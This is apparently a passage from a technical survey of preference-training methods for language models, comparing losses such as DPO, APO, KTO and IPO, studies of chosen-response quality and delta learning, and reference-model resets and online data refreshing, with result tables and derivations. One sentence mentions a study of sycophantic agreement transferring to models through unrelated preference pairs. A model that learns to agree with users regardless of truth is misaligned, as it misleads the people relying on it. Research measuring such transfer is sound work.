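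In a rare test of the reference model's contribution within one method, Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's reference model with a uniform distribution, which gives every response the same probability. Accuracy fell by 6 points on GSM8K and by 1 point on BIG-Bench Hard. They also raised $\lambda_D$ to 1.75, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the reference model's effect. Nearby values of $\lambda_D$ gave worse results.

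### The losses side by side

The final table gives the first pushes on log-probabilities with $\beta=0.1$, or $\beta=2$ for SimPO, and otherwise uses the settings from the examples above. Because optimisers rescale gradients, the balance between the two pushes within a row is more informative than differences in their size between rows.

| Loss | Anchor | First push (chosen, rejected) | Where the push stops |
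|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None apart from the other response | +0.05, −0.05 | Fades as the margin grows |
| APO-zero | Zero, for each reward | +0.025, −0.025 | Fades as each reward moves away from zero |
| APO-down | Zero for the chosen reward, plus the margin | 0, −0.025 | Chosen: reverses when its reward exceeds the margin in size. Rejected: fades as the margin grows |
| KTO | Estimated KL divergence times $\beta$ | +0.025, −0.025 | Fades as each reward moves away from the anchor |
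| BCO | Running average of rewards | +0.05, −0.05 | Fades as each reward passes the average in the intended direction |
| Cal-DPO | Rewards of +0.5 and −0.5 | +10.5, −10.5 | At the targets, almost exactly |
| mDPO, without the image term | Threshold of zero for the chosen reward, plus the margin | +0.10, −0.05 | Chosen: fades once its reward and the margin are both large. Rejected: fades as the margin grows |
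| DPO-Positive | Zero, as a floor for the chosen reward | +0.05, −0.05 | Fades as the penalised margin grows |
| DPO with likelihood term | Probability of 1 for the chosen response, plus the margin | +1.05, −0.05 | Chosen: only at a probability of 1. Rejected: fades as the margin grows |
| Bounded-DPO | Limit on the rejected response's contribution | +0.05, −0.025 | Chosen: fades after a large rise. Rejected: fades after a small fall |
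| IPO | Margin of 0.5 | +10, −10 | At the target margin |
| SimPO | Gap of $\gamma$ between scaled log-probabilities | +0.038, −0.038 | Fades once the gap passes $\gamma$ |
| ORPO | Probability of 1 for the chosen response, plus the odds ratio | +0.027, −0.002 | Chosen: only at a probability of 1. Rejected: fades as the odds ratio grows |

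## Whether the chosen responses are better than the model

Most of the losses above push the chosen response up, but APO-down is designed to push it down. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed choosing between these approaches based on whether the chosen responses are better or worse than the model's own answers. They tested this rule by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets with five losses. Other researchers have since kept the loss fixed and varied the quality of the responses, and some of their results seem at first to contradict the rule.

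### Four datasets from the same prompts

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built preference pairs for 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback in four ways. Three of these used GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Dataset | Chosen response | Rejected response | Chosen compared with Llama's answers | Shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy judge | Better of two responses from other models | The other response | Mostly worse | 18% |
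| On-policy judge | Better of two answers from Llama | The other answer | Slightly better | 39% |
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | Better | 43% |
| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | Better | 24% |

For contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR), D'Oosterlinck and colleagues prompted GPT-4 Turbo to act as a teacher and make a student's answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, while copying everything that needed no correction. In one example, Llama had counted two Parisian restaurants in a table that listed three. The revision corrects the number and keeps the outline of the answer, but it also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. The researchers discarded revisions that changed the length too much, which left about 29,000 CLAIR pairs.

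Revising is meant to remove irrelevant differences between the two responses. If they differ in accuracy, tone, length and layout, the label doesn't show which difference mattered. The last column of the table gives the number of distinct tokens that appear in both responses as a share of those that appear in either. By this measure, CLAIR pairs are only slightly more alike than two answers from the same model.

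### How well the rule predicted the results

Each run made 18 passes through its dataset with $\beta=0.1$. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saved the model after every pass and tested all 18 versions on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. They used two editions of the benchmark with different questions. Before training, Llama scored 41.45% on the June 2024 edition and 40.5% on the August 2024 edition. The tables give the change in percentage points for the best of the 18 versions, with the mean of all 18 in brackets. KTO-pair is the paired form of KTO.

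June edition:

| Loss | Off-policy judge | On-policy judge | CLAIR | Stronger Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.10 (−0.74) | 4.00 (0.56) | 0.55 (−1.68) | −5.00 (−6.94) |
| KTO-pair | −1.00 (−2.89) | 2.45 (−0.51) | 2.15 (0.79) | −1.20 (−5.21) |
| APO-zero | 0.80 (−1.99) | 4.65 (0.02) | 7.65 (2.93) | −1.70 (−2.72) |
| APO-down | 2.70 (0.64) | 3.65 (1.60) | −1.05 (−5.22) | −6.50 (−12.51) |
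| SFT on chosen | −1.95 (−1.63) | 0.65 (−0.91) | 0.95 (−1.63) | 2.45 (0.49) |

August edition:

| Loss | Off-policy judge | On-policy judge | CLAIR | Stronger Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.30 (2.85) | 5.20 (2.71) | 5.05 (2.77) | −3.10 (−4.40) |
| KTO-pair | 4.05 (1.18) | 5.05 (1.13) | 4.65 (2.92) | 2.25 (0.50) |
| APO-zero | 4.65 (1.26) | 5.35 (2.19) | 5.95 (4.39) | −4.85 (−12.02) |
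| APO-down | 4.80 (3.52) | 4.25 (3.06) | −1.20 (−3.61) | 1.65 (0.16) |
| SFT on chosen | 2.85 (0.42) | 4.20 (2.55) | 2.70 (0.92) | 5.05 (2.73) |

(One of the June figures for SFT on off-policy pairs must be wrong, because a mean can't be higher than the maximum.)

The strongest support for the rule comes from CLAIR, where the chosen responses are better than Llama's answers. APO-zero did best there, and APO-down never got back to the starting score. Their means differ by about 8 points in both editions, so lowering the probability of good responses seems to harm the model. Support is weaker for the opposite case. APO-down came first on every measure on off-policy pairs, as predicted, but its best version beat APO-zero's by only 0.15 points in August.

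On the on-policy pairs, APO-zero had the best single version in both editions, but APO-down had the highest mean in both. The means conflict with D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' view that this dataset is a success for APO-zero. They reason that the better of two answers should be slightly better than Llama's average.

APO-zero's advantage over DPO on CLAIR is also uncertain, since it was 7.1 points in June but only 0.9 in August. The best-version scores are too optimistic because D'Oosterlinck and colleagues picked the best version on the same benchmark they used to report its score. The June scores for APO-zero on CLAIR have a standard deviation of 1.98 points. If 18 independent scores varied that much by chance, the highest would exceed their mean by about 3.6 points on average. In the actual run, it exceeded the mean by 4.7 points.

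A comparison in the appendix gives some idea of how much results can vary when the loss stays essentially the same. APO-zero has one term for each response, so splitting every pair into two separate examples changes its gradient over the whole dataset only by a constant factor. Otherwise, the split affects only which responses share a batch and possibly the number of updates. Yet the best June gain on CLAIR fell from 7.65 points to 1.40, and the mean fell from 2.93 to −1.49. On the on-policy pairs, the split raised both means. A difference of two or three points between losses in a single run is therefore weak evidence. The 8-point gap between the APO variants on CLAIR is harder to dismiss.

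About 4 points of the 7.65-point gain came from the 267 questions from TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, on which accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. On the 231 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, accuracy fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. The best model from each of the other three datasets also lost accuracy on MMLU.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured AlpacaEval win rates for only the two best versions from each run. The largest gain was 7.6 points, for APO-down on the on-policy pairs, while APO-zero on CLAIR gained 5.1 points. DPO slightly outperformed APO-down on the off-policy pairs. The rule therefore did less well on this second benchmark, although the evidence is limited.

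### Good responses that made the model worse

The Stronger Preferred dataset is a problem for any rule that selects a loss by quality alone. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the dataset's chosen responses without having to preserve Llama's text, and they were better than Llama's answers. APO-zero is therefore the right loss under such a rule, but it made the model worse in both editions. SFT on the same chosen responses did better than all four preference losses, with a best gain of 5.05 points in August. The model could therefore learn something useful from the chosen responses, and the damage came from contrasting them with the rejected ones.

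The training curves showed no sign of a problem. On held-out pairs, the log-probabilities and rewards followed very similar paths for CLAIR and Stronger Preferred. In both datasets, the rejected response started out likely, because Llama had written it, and the chosen response started out unlikely. The margin grew under every loss. On CLAIR, the rejected response was still more probable than the chosen one after training, even though the chosen response had the higher implicit reward. SimPO, which has no reference model, could therefore keep making large updates on pairs like these.

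D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to how the paired responses differ. Training can lower a preference loss through any difference between the chosen and rejected responses. Most differences in a CLAIR pair are improvements, whereas in a Stronger Preferred pair, GPT-4 Turbo's own answer also differs from Llama's in style, length and structure. After training on Stronger Preferred with APO-down, the model's AlpacaEval responses were about 10,000 characters longer on average.

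This explanation fits the results, but the four datasets differ in quality, similarity and source at the same time. Training weaker and stronger models on the same pairs would test the rule more cleanly, but D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained only one model.

### Learning from two weak responses

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) studied models that were already at least as good as the chosen responses they were trained on. They propose that preference training can still make such a model better than the chosen responses, if those responses are better than the rejected ones in some informative way. The "delta" is this difference in quality. They expect SFT on the chosen responses alone to harm the model, or at best not help.

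The first test of the idea used a countable feature, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally averaged 5.9. After SFT on responses with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it averaged 81.1 and turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on both sides left it almost unchanged from 5.9. The model had clearly learned from the pairs whether to write more or fewer headings, but nothing in the data indicated where to stop, and it went far beyond the chosen examples.

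For general quality, they removed all UltraFeedback responses written by models close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's level. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | SFT on chosen | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

DPO's gains here are small, but the contrast with SFT is large. In another test, Geng and colleagues trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model. Its average score rose by 0.4 points, but fell by 0.7 when they reversed the preference. No chosen response in this experiment could be better than what the model already wrote.

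The gains were larger for Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had undergone SFT but no preference training. The developers of Tülu 3 had built their preference data with responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters and used GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts but no judge, taking the chosen responses from one small model and the rejected ones from an even smaller model of the same family. The averages below cover eleven benchmarks.

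| Source of the pairs | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average of Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several, mostly much stronger | 63.0 |

Part of Tülu's average improvement could come from imitating a stronger model. On MATH, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 and Tülu 31.2 before this training, and Tülu then rose to 42.6. But imitation can't explain the result on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Tülu started ahead of Qwen, 71.3 to 64.0, and still rose to 78.6 after training on Qwen's responses.

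### Why the difference can be enough

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, where the model being trained (the student) and the sources of the chosen and rejected labels (the teachers) are all vectors. A vector's accuracy depends only on its angle to the vector of the correct rule. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of these angles for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. On average, a training step moves the student along the better teacher's vector minus the worse teacher's, both scaled to length one. The student begins to improve if

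$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,n$$

where $n$ measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the same direction as the student's own errors.

For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the left side is about 0.10. If the teachers' errors point in random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions, the right side is typically about 0.01 in magnitude. The student improves even though it was better than both teachers, because only the difference in quality between the teachers matters.

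The proof assumes that the errors are unrelated. Language models learn from similar text, so they may well share errors, and $n$ could then be much larger. The loss in the proof also pushes equally on both labels and has no anchor, so the proof can't show whether an anchored loss would do better.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family, applies the idea to a reasoning model. Its developers had completions that were no longer effective as training data by themselves. To build the Dolci Think DPO dataset, they paired these with even worse rejected responses, which they made as poor as possible to widen the difference. They describe preference tuning as a way to gain capabilities that SFT alone cannot provide.

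### Do the chosen responses set a ceiling?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion with the same starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt from best to worst, and then trained on different combinations. On the UltraFeedback prompts, the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate was 12.7% before training and changed as follows:

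| Quality of the varied response | Best chosen response, rejected varied | Worst rejected response, chosen varied |
|---|---|---|
| Best | – | 36.5% |
| High | 33.6% | 30.9% |
| Medium | 34.2% | 26.7% |
| Low | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| Worst | 36.5% | – |

Changing the chosen response had a much larger effect. But improving it while keeping the worst rejected response also widens the gap between the two, so Pan and colleagues built more datasets to separate these effects. Better chosen responses raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant, while widening the gap with the same chosen responses raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. They conclude that the quality of the chosen responses effectively limits what the model can learn.

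The effect is smaller and less regular on other benchmarks. As the chosen responses improved from low to best, accuracy on GSM8K was 79.3%, 78.6%, 79.5% and 80.4%. Even training on UltraFeedback's pairs of low and worst responses doubled the AlpacaEval win rate, as delta learning would predict if those chosen responses were no better than Tülu's own.

Pan and colleagues also give a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions from which the chosen and rejected responses come. If the two responses in a pair are independent, the best policy is

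$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

They derive the ceiling from a special case. If $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, then $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and the policy exactly reproduces the distribution of the chosen responses. An experiment close to this case supports the derivation. When the current policy supplied the rejected responses, DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, similar to the 35.8% from SFT on the chosen responses alone.

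The formula sets no such limit when the rejected responses come from a weaker source. Suppose that every answer is either right or wrong, and that 60% of the chosen responses are right, 40% of the rejected ones and 80% of the reference model's. With $\beta=1$, the odds of a right answer rise from 4 to 9, so accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. With $\beta=0.1$, accuracy exceeds 99.9%. Real models don't fit the data perfectly, but the example shows that Pan and colleagues' own theorem allows delta learning.

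### When all the pairs come from two models

Geng and colleagues always label the larger model's response as chosen. GPT-4o's judgements matched this label for 80.5% of the pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, and relabelling the data with those judgements made little difference to the results. Another weakness of the method is that two models differ in their tendencies as well as in quality, and with a fixed pair, the larger model's tendencies always appear in the chosen response and the smaller model's in the rejected one.

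Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how strong this signal is. If a stylistic feature appears in a fraction $p_c$ of the chosen responses and $p_r$ of the rejected ones, a classifier that looks only at that feature can pick the chosen response with an accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r|$$

Suppose the chosen responses come from a larger model that uses bullet points in 80% of its answers, and the rejected responses come from a smaller model that uses them in 30%. Guessing which response was chosen from bullet points alone is then 75% accurate. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this accuracy. When the responses come from many models and a judge picks between them, a given style can appear in both chosen and rejected responses, so it predicts the label less well.

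Curci and colleagues tested this by regenerating all the responses in the preference data for OLMo2-1B-SFT with fixed pairs of models. The original responses came from many models and were ranked by a judge. Training on the original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while training on the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average. They also trained six other models on pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. Three of the six got worse, and the others stayed the same or improved much less than with the original data. Using more models to generate the responses, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the trained models.

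This result disagrees with that of Geng and colleagues, whose Qwen pairs raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT's score from 50.0 to 55.0, about as much as its original preference data did. The two groups trained different models, used different models to write the responses and tested on different benchmarks, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Because Curci and colleagues tried pairs from several model families, one unlucky choice of models is unlikely to explain their result. They also report that Olmo 3's developers found judged pairs and delta pairs to be complementary.

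Traits other than formatting may transfer in the same way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tests whether models learn a tendency to agree with the user from preference pairs unrelated to agreement. The models tested include Tülu-3-8B-SFT trained on one of Olmo 3's preference datasets.

### Whether the findings conflict

The APO rule and delta learning both imply that a model can learn from a pair in which both responses are worse than its own. Under the APO rule, APO-down is the best loss for such a pair, but the choice of loss looks less important given that plain DPO produced gains from weak pairs in the delta learning experiments. Geng and colleagues also succeeded with SimPO, but they did not try a loss designed to lower the chosen response's probability, so it is unknown whether APO-down would have improved their results.

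Pan and colleagues' measurements also fit delta learning more easily than their claim about a ceiling does. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Better chosen responses helped until they reached roughly the level of the model being trained, and made little difference after that. The gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses mattered up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. Pan and colleagues did not compare their chosen responses with Tülu's own answers, so some of their improvement may come from responses below Tülu's level, where Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters. The gaps in Pan and colleagues' data may also have been wide enough already that widening them made little difference. Pan and colleagues used a different reward model to measure quality, so the two scales can't be compared directly. The ceiling does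 not hold in general, however, because Tülu overtook its chosen responses on IFEval.

Studies disagree about whether very good chosen responses help. Pan and colleagues found that better chosen responses consistently improved results, but DPO on Stronger Preferred, which had excellent chosen responses, made Llama worse. Similarly, two of Geng and colleagues' 21 datasets left Tülu below its starting score. Both took their chosen responses from the largest model, Qwen 2.5 72B, and their rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. The log-probabilities of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this likelihood displacement is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

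Neither APO variant fits this case, in which both responses should become more likely. APO-zero would always push the chosen response up, but that push weakens as the response loses probability, so it might not prevent a large fall. The choice of anchor can't be the whole explanation, because DPO improved Tülu when the same chosen responses from the 72B model were paired with rejected responses from the 7B model or a smaller one. Those chosen responses were just as far above Tülu's level.

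## Updating the reference model and the data during training

An anchor that suits a model at the start of training can become wrong as the model improves. In the earlier example with scores of 8 and 6, if the model's answers score 7, the ideal changes in log-probability are +5 for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one. Once its answers reach 8.5, the ideal changes from then on are −2.5 and −12.5. The difference is still 10, so the preference hasn't changed, but the chosen response should now become less likely.

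Developers can update the reference model or collect new responses from the current policy. Many experiments with online training do both at once, so it is hard to tell which one helped.

### Resetting the reference model

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, keep the DPO, IPO and KTO losses as they are and change only the reference model. They call the results TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO, after trust-region methods, which optimise within a limited range around a recent policy. A hard update copies the policy's parameters into the reference model every $\tau$ steps. A soft update moves the reference model's parameters part of the way at every step:

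$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

A hard update resets every implicit reward to zero without changing the policy. The table continues the first DPO example, with $\beta=0.1$.

| Stage | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Margin | Weight on the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −50 | −48 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After some training | −45 | −58 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
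| Just after a hard update | −45 | −58 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After the same changes again | −40 | −68 | 1.5 | 0.18 |

With the original reference model, the margin in the last row would be 3 and the weight 0.05. A reset also restores the pushes of the other losses. IPO's push is zero once the difference between the two log-ratios reaches its target of 5, and a reset returns the push to 10. The difference can then grow by another 5 before it reaches the target, so IPO no longer sets a fixed limit on it. KTO's pushes return to 0.025, their size at the start of training.

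Suppose that training reached the best policy for DPO's objective before every reset. Each phase would multiply a response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to normalisation, so after $K$ phases

$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the policy that a single phase would reach with $\beta/K$. Ten phases with $\beta=0.1$ would therefore produce the same policy as one phase with $\beta=0.01$. Any advantage of resetting over a lower $\beta$ has to come from how the policy changes before it reaches the optimum, which matters because real training stops well short of that point.

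Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from the curvature of the loss. The DPO loss becomes flatter as the margin grows. They think that if the probabilities of both responses have started to fall by then, the fall is hard to reverse. Resetting the reference model makes the loss steep again.

But a reset changes only the size of DPO's gradient on a pair, not its direction. In the invented example with squared gradient lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the step after the reset lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 0.50 instead of 0.18. A more likely benefit is that the reset gives every pair the same weight again, whereas plain DPO gives more weight to the pairs it has not yet learned, some of which are mislabelled.

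Resetting the reference model could even make a loss with an anchor at zero work less well. In the same example, APO-zero raises the chosen response by 0.56 when the rewards have fallen to −1 and −3. After a reset, both rewards are zero and the next step lowers the chosen response by 0.25, because the rewards no longer include the earlier fall. DPO-Positive's floor would also move down with the reference model. A reset also does not reverse the push on the chosen responses when the model already produces better ones, so the developer would still have to switch to APO-down.

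### What the resets achieved

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback prompts. The base version had undergone SFT on a public dialogue dataset and learned from existing pairs of responses. The instruct version generated eight responses to each prompt and learned from the best and worst. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates in per cent.

| Loss | Base: fixed reference | Base: soft | Base: hard | Instruct: fixed reference | Instruct: soft | Instruct: hard |
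|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

The data were the same in each row, so stale responses can't explain the gains. But the gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the scores for the fixed reference come from the SimPO paper and the settings used here ($\alpha=0.8$ and $\tau=32$) were the best for DPO and IPO in a search on the same benchmark. With $\alpha=0.1$, TR-DPO scored 17.2% on the base model, slightly below plain DPO.

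On MixEval, where the questions have known answers, the resets made almost no difference. The base model averaged 64.8 before preference training, 71.2 after DPO, 71.1 after soft TR-DPO, and 71.3 after hard TR-DPO. The resets seem to have improved how the model writes open-ended answers more than its accuracy.

The evidence from Pythia models of 2.8 to 12 billion parameters is mixed. TR-DPO won more comparisons against DPO than it lost in 8 of 12 settings. In one of these, which trained the 2.8B model to summarise Reddit posts with a hard update every 512 steps, TR-DPO won 47% of comparisons and lost 42%. One pass through that dataset takes about 573 steps at the stated batch size, so the only hard update came about 60 steps before the end, when the learning rate was already low. That update seems unlikely to have had much effect.

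The soft updates are also puzzling. If they happen at every step with $\alpha=0.8$, the reference model trails the policy by about a quarter of one step's movement. Gorbatovski and colleagues found training unstable when they made hard updates more often than every 16 steps, even though any of the hard updates would leave a much larger gap on average. Perhaps copying the whole policy at once is itself harmful, or the soft updates were less frequent than the description implies.

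The best evidence for resetting the reference model rather than lowering $\beta$ comes from the 2.8B model trained on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 rated how models trained with different values of $\beta$ responded to 150 provocative prompts. Among models that had moved far from the SFT model, those trained with resets scored higher than those trained without them at the same KL divergence. In one such comparison, both the chosen and the rejected responses were more likely under TR-DPO than under DPO, so less probability had moved to responses outside the pairs. The resets may not account for all of this difference, because TR-DPO used a $\beta$ of 0.03 and DPO used 0.01.

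### Fixed and moving anchors in ADPO

Wang (2025), in *ADPO*, also compares a fixed reference model with one that follows the policy. In anchored direct preference optimisation (ADPO), "anchor" means the reference model itself. Write $d$ for the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and $q$ for the probability that the label is right. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}}=-q\log\sigma(d/\tau)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-d/\tau)$$

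where $\tau$ is now a temperature. With $q=1$ and $\tau=1/\beta$, this is exactly the DPO loss. It depends only on the difference $d$, so unlike APO it does not determine whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely. ADPO also has a version that matches a target distribution over more than two responses.

Wang reports that ADPO improves on "standard DPO" by 12% to 93%, but this baseline has no reference model, so the gains don't show an improvement on DPO as other researchers define it. The ADPO runs used a reference model that Wang had briefly trained on clean data.

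When labels are uncertain, repeatedly resetting the reference model makes the policy more confident than the data justify. For a label with probability $q=0.9$, the loss stops moving the policy when $d/\tau$ reaches $\log 9$, or about 2.2. After a reset, the same label moves the policy another 2.2. The total shift from the original reference model is then 4.4, which would be right for a label with a probability of about 99%.

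Wang tested fixed and moving reference models on small networks that rank four candidates from noisy synthetic data. Wang kept the fixed reference unchanged for 80 passes through the data and reset the moving one to match the policy every five passes. The table shows the probability the networks gave the best candidate.

| Problem in the data | Fixed | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise with outliers | 0.702 | 0.780 |
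| Flipped labels | 0.740 | 0.785 |
| Heavy-tailed noise | 0.709 | 0.759 |
| Test inputs differ from training inputs | 0.706 | 0.698 |

Wang calculates these shares from the policy's log-ratios to the reference model, not from the policy alone. The two columns are therefore hard to compare because they measure progress from different starting points. In another test, small networks learned from a trained teacher to control simulated robots. The fixed anchor gave better results on one robot, and a slowly moving anchor gave better results on the other. None of these experiments used a language model, so they offer little guidance on when to update the reference model in preference training.

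### Refreshing the responses

The second remedy replaces the old pairs with new ones from the current policy. The chosen response is then the better of two recent answers from the model, so it remains better than a typical answer as the model improves. This suits a loss that raises the chosen response's probability, such as APO-zero.

Lanchantin and colleagues varied $s$, the number of training steps between refreshes. For mathematics, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NuminaMath problems, with a correct solution as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

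| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test problems | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

The standard errors on Math500 are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the last four rows are effectively tied. Using responses up to 100 steps old did not measurably lower scores, and it lets the developer generate all the responses for an interval in parallel. The choice between DPO and GRPO made little difference when the responses were recent.

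The gap of about 5 points between offline DPO and the rest may not be due to stale responses alone. In the semi-online and online DPO runs on mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model along with the responses, whereas offline DPO kept the original one. They had to update it to keep training stable. Because the model's shorter solutions were initially correct more often than its longer ones, online DPO with a fixed reference model could favour shorter solutions until they became extremely short and less accurate.

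Their experiment on instruction following better isolates the effect of new responses, because all the DPO runs used the same loss and kept the original reference model. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 53.2% with offline training to 81.6% with a refresh every 10 steps, nearly as high as with fully online training. Online DPO also beat GRPO on AlpacaEval, though GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge.

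Even this comparison doesn't separate the effect of fresh data from the effect of more data. Training used 1,000 prompts for up to 1,500 steps of 32 prompts each, or about 48 passes. Offline DPO trained on the same response pairs in every pass, while online DPO trained on new ones. Lanchantin and colleagues limited the harm from repetition by choosing the best checkpoint on held-out prompts, but an offline dataset with many more responses per prompt might still have narrowed the gap.

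They also added a likelihood term for the chosen response to semi-online and online DPO on mathematics, but it brought no benefit. They attribute this to the chosen responses losing little probability in these runs. Razin and colleagues found severe displacement with data that were on-policy at the start of training, so regularly refreshing the data may help where a single round of sampling does not. The tasks also differ, since correct and incorrect solutions contrast more clearly than two refusals.

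In every mathematics run with refreshed responses, the model's next-token probabilities became much more concentrated, and attempts to prevent this did not reliably work. The gains from refreshing were also specific to the task, as online DPO on user prompts reduced Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%.

### Matching online training with offline data

Liu and colleagues asked whether a changed loss could make up for old responses. Their Humanline variants of DPO, KTO and GRPO combine a moving reference model with a limit on each token's log-ratio. With an update at every step, training proceeds as follows:

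1. The program computes the loss and its gradient.
2. It copies the current policy into the reference model.
3. The optimiser changes the policy.

The policy is therefore one training step ahead of its reference model when the program next computes the loss. A trust-region hard update would instead copy the policy to the reference model after the third step. The two models would then always be identical, so every margin would be zero and every pair would have a weight of 0.5, however much the last training step had changed it. Liu and colleagues found that copying the policy at this later point gave worse results.

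The program limits each token's log-ratio before adding them up, so that a few tokens whose probabilities have changed sharply don't dominate the update. By default, it keeps the ratio of a token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model between 0.22 and 4.48. If a token's probability is 0.1 under the reference model and 0.5 under the policy, its ratio of 5 is above the limit, and the token contributes nothing to the next gradient.

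Liu and colleagues derive the method from prospect theory, in which people overestimate the probability of extreme outcomes. They prove that the clipping in PPO and GRPO is a special case of sampling with this bias. They do not measure how people perceive a language model's probabilities, so good results for the loss are only weak evidence for the explanation from prospect theory.

The instruction-following experiments used Llama3-8B-Instruct, trained on responses that other models had written to UltraFeedback prompts. Online training with the same reward model produced AlpacaEval win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as ordinary offline training. The Humanline losses closed this gap without any new responses. Updating the reference model accounted for most of the improvement, but matching online training also required the limit on token ratios. Humanline GRPO on offline data took about twice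 as long as ordinary offline GRPO, while online GRPO took over 12 times as long.

The online runs in this comparison sampled new responses every 32 steps, which makes them semi-online by Lanchantin and colleagues' definition. They also reset the reference model at the same time, so part of their original advantage may have come from the resets. On these data, the fixed reference model seems to have limited performance more than the age of the responses did.

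Lanchantin and colleagues, by contrast, got a large gain from new responses while keeping the reference model fixed. Both findings can hold if updating the data and updating the reference model partly substitute for each other. Liu and colleagues' results support this, since the Humanline losses improved online training only slightly.

Offline data can replace new responses only if it is suitable. Liu and colleagues split their dataset by how likely the responses were under the initial model. Training on the least likely quarter, whose tokens had a typical probability of 36% to 70%, gave significantly worse results even with the Humanline loss. A developer whose pairs come from a very different model may therefore still need new responses.

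For mathematics, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO and sampled new solutions every 64 steps instead of every step, keeping the total amount of data the same. Ordinary GRPO became significantly worse, while the Humanline version matched fully online training at 59.3% on Math500, but only when they updated the reference model every 12 to 24 steps. Updating it at every step made the reward collapse. The experiment shows that GRPO with a changed loss can learn from older solutions without losing accuracy, but it did not test training on a fixed dataset.

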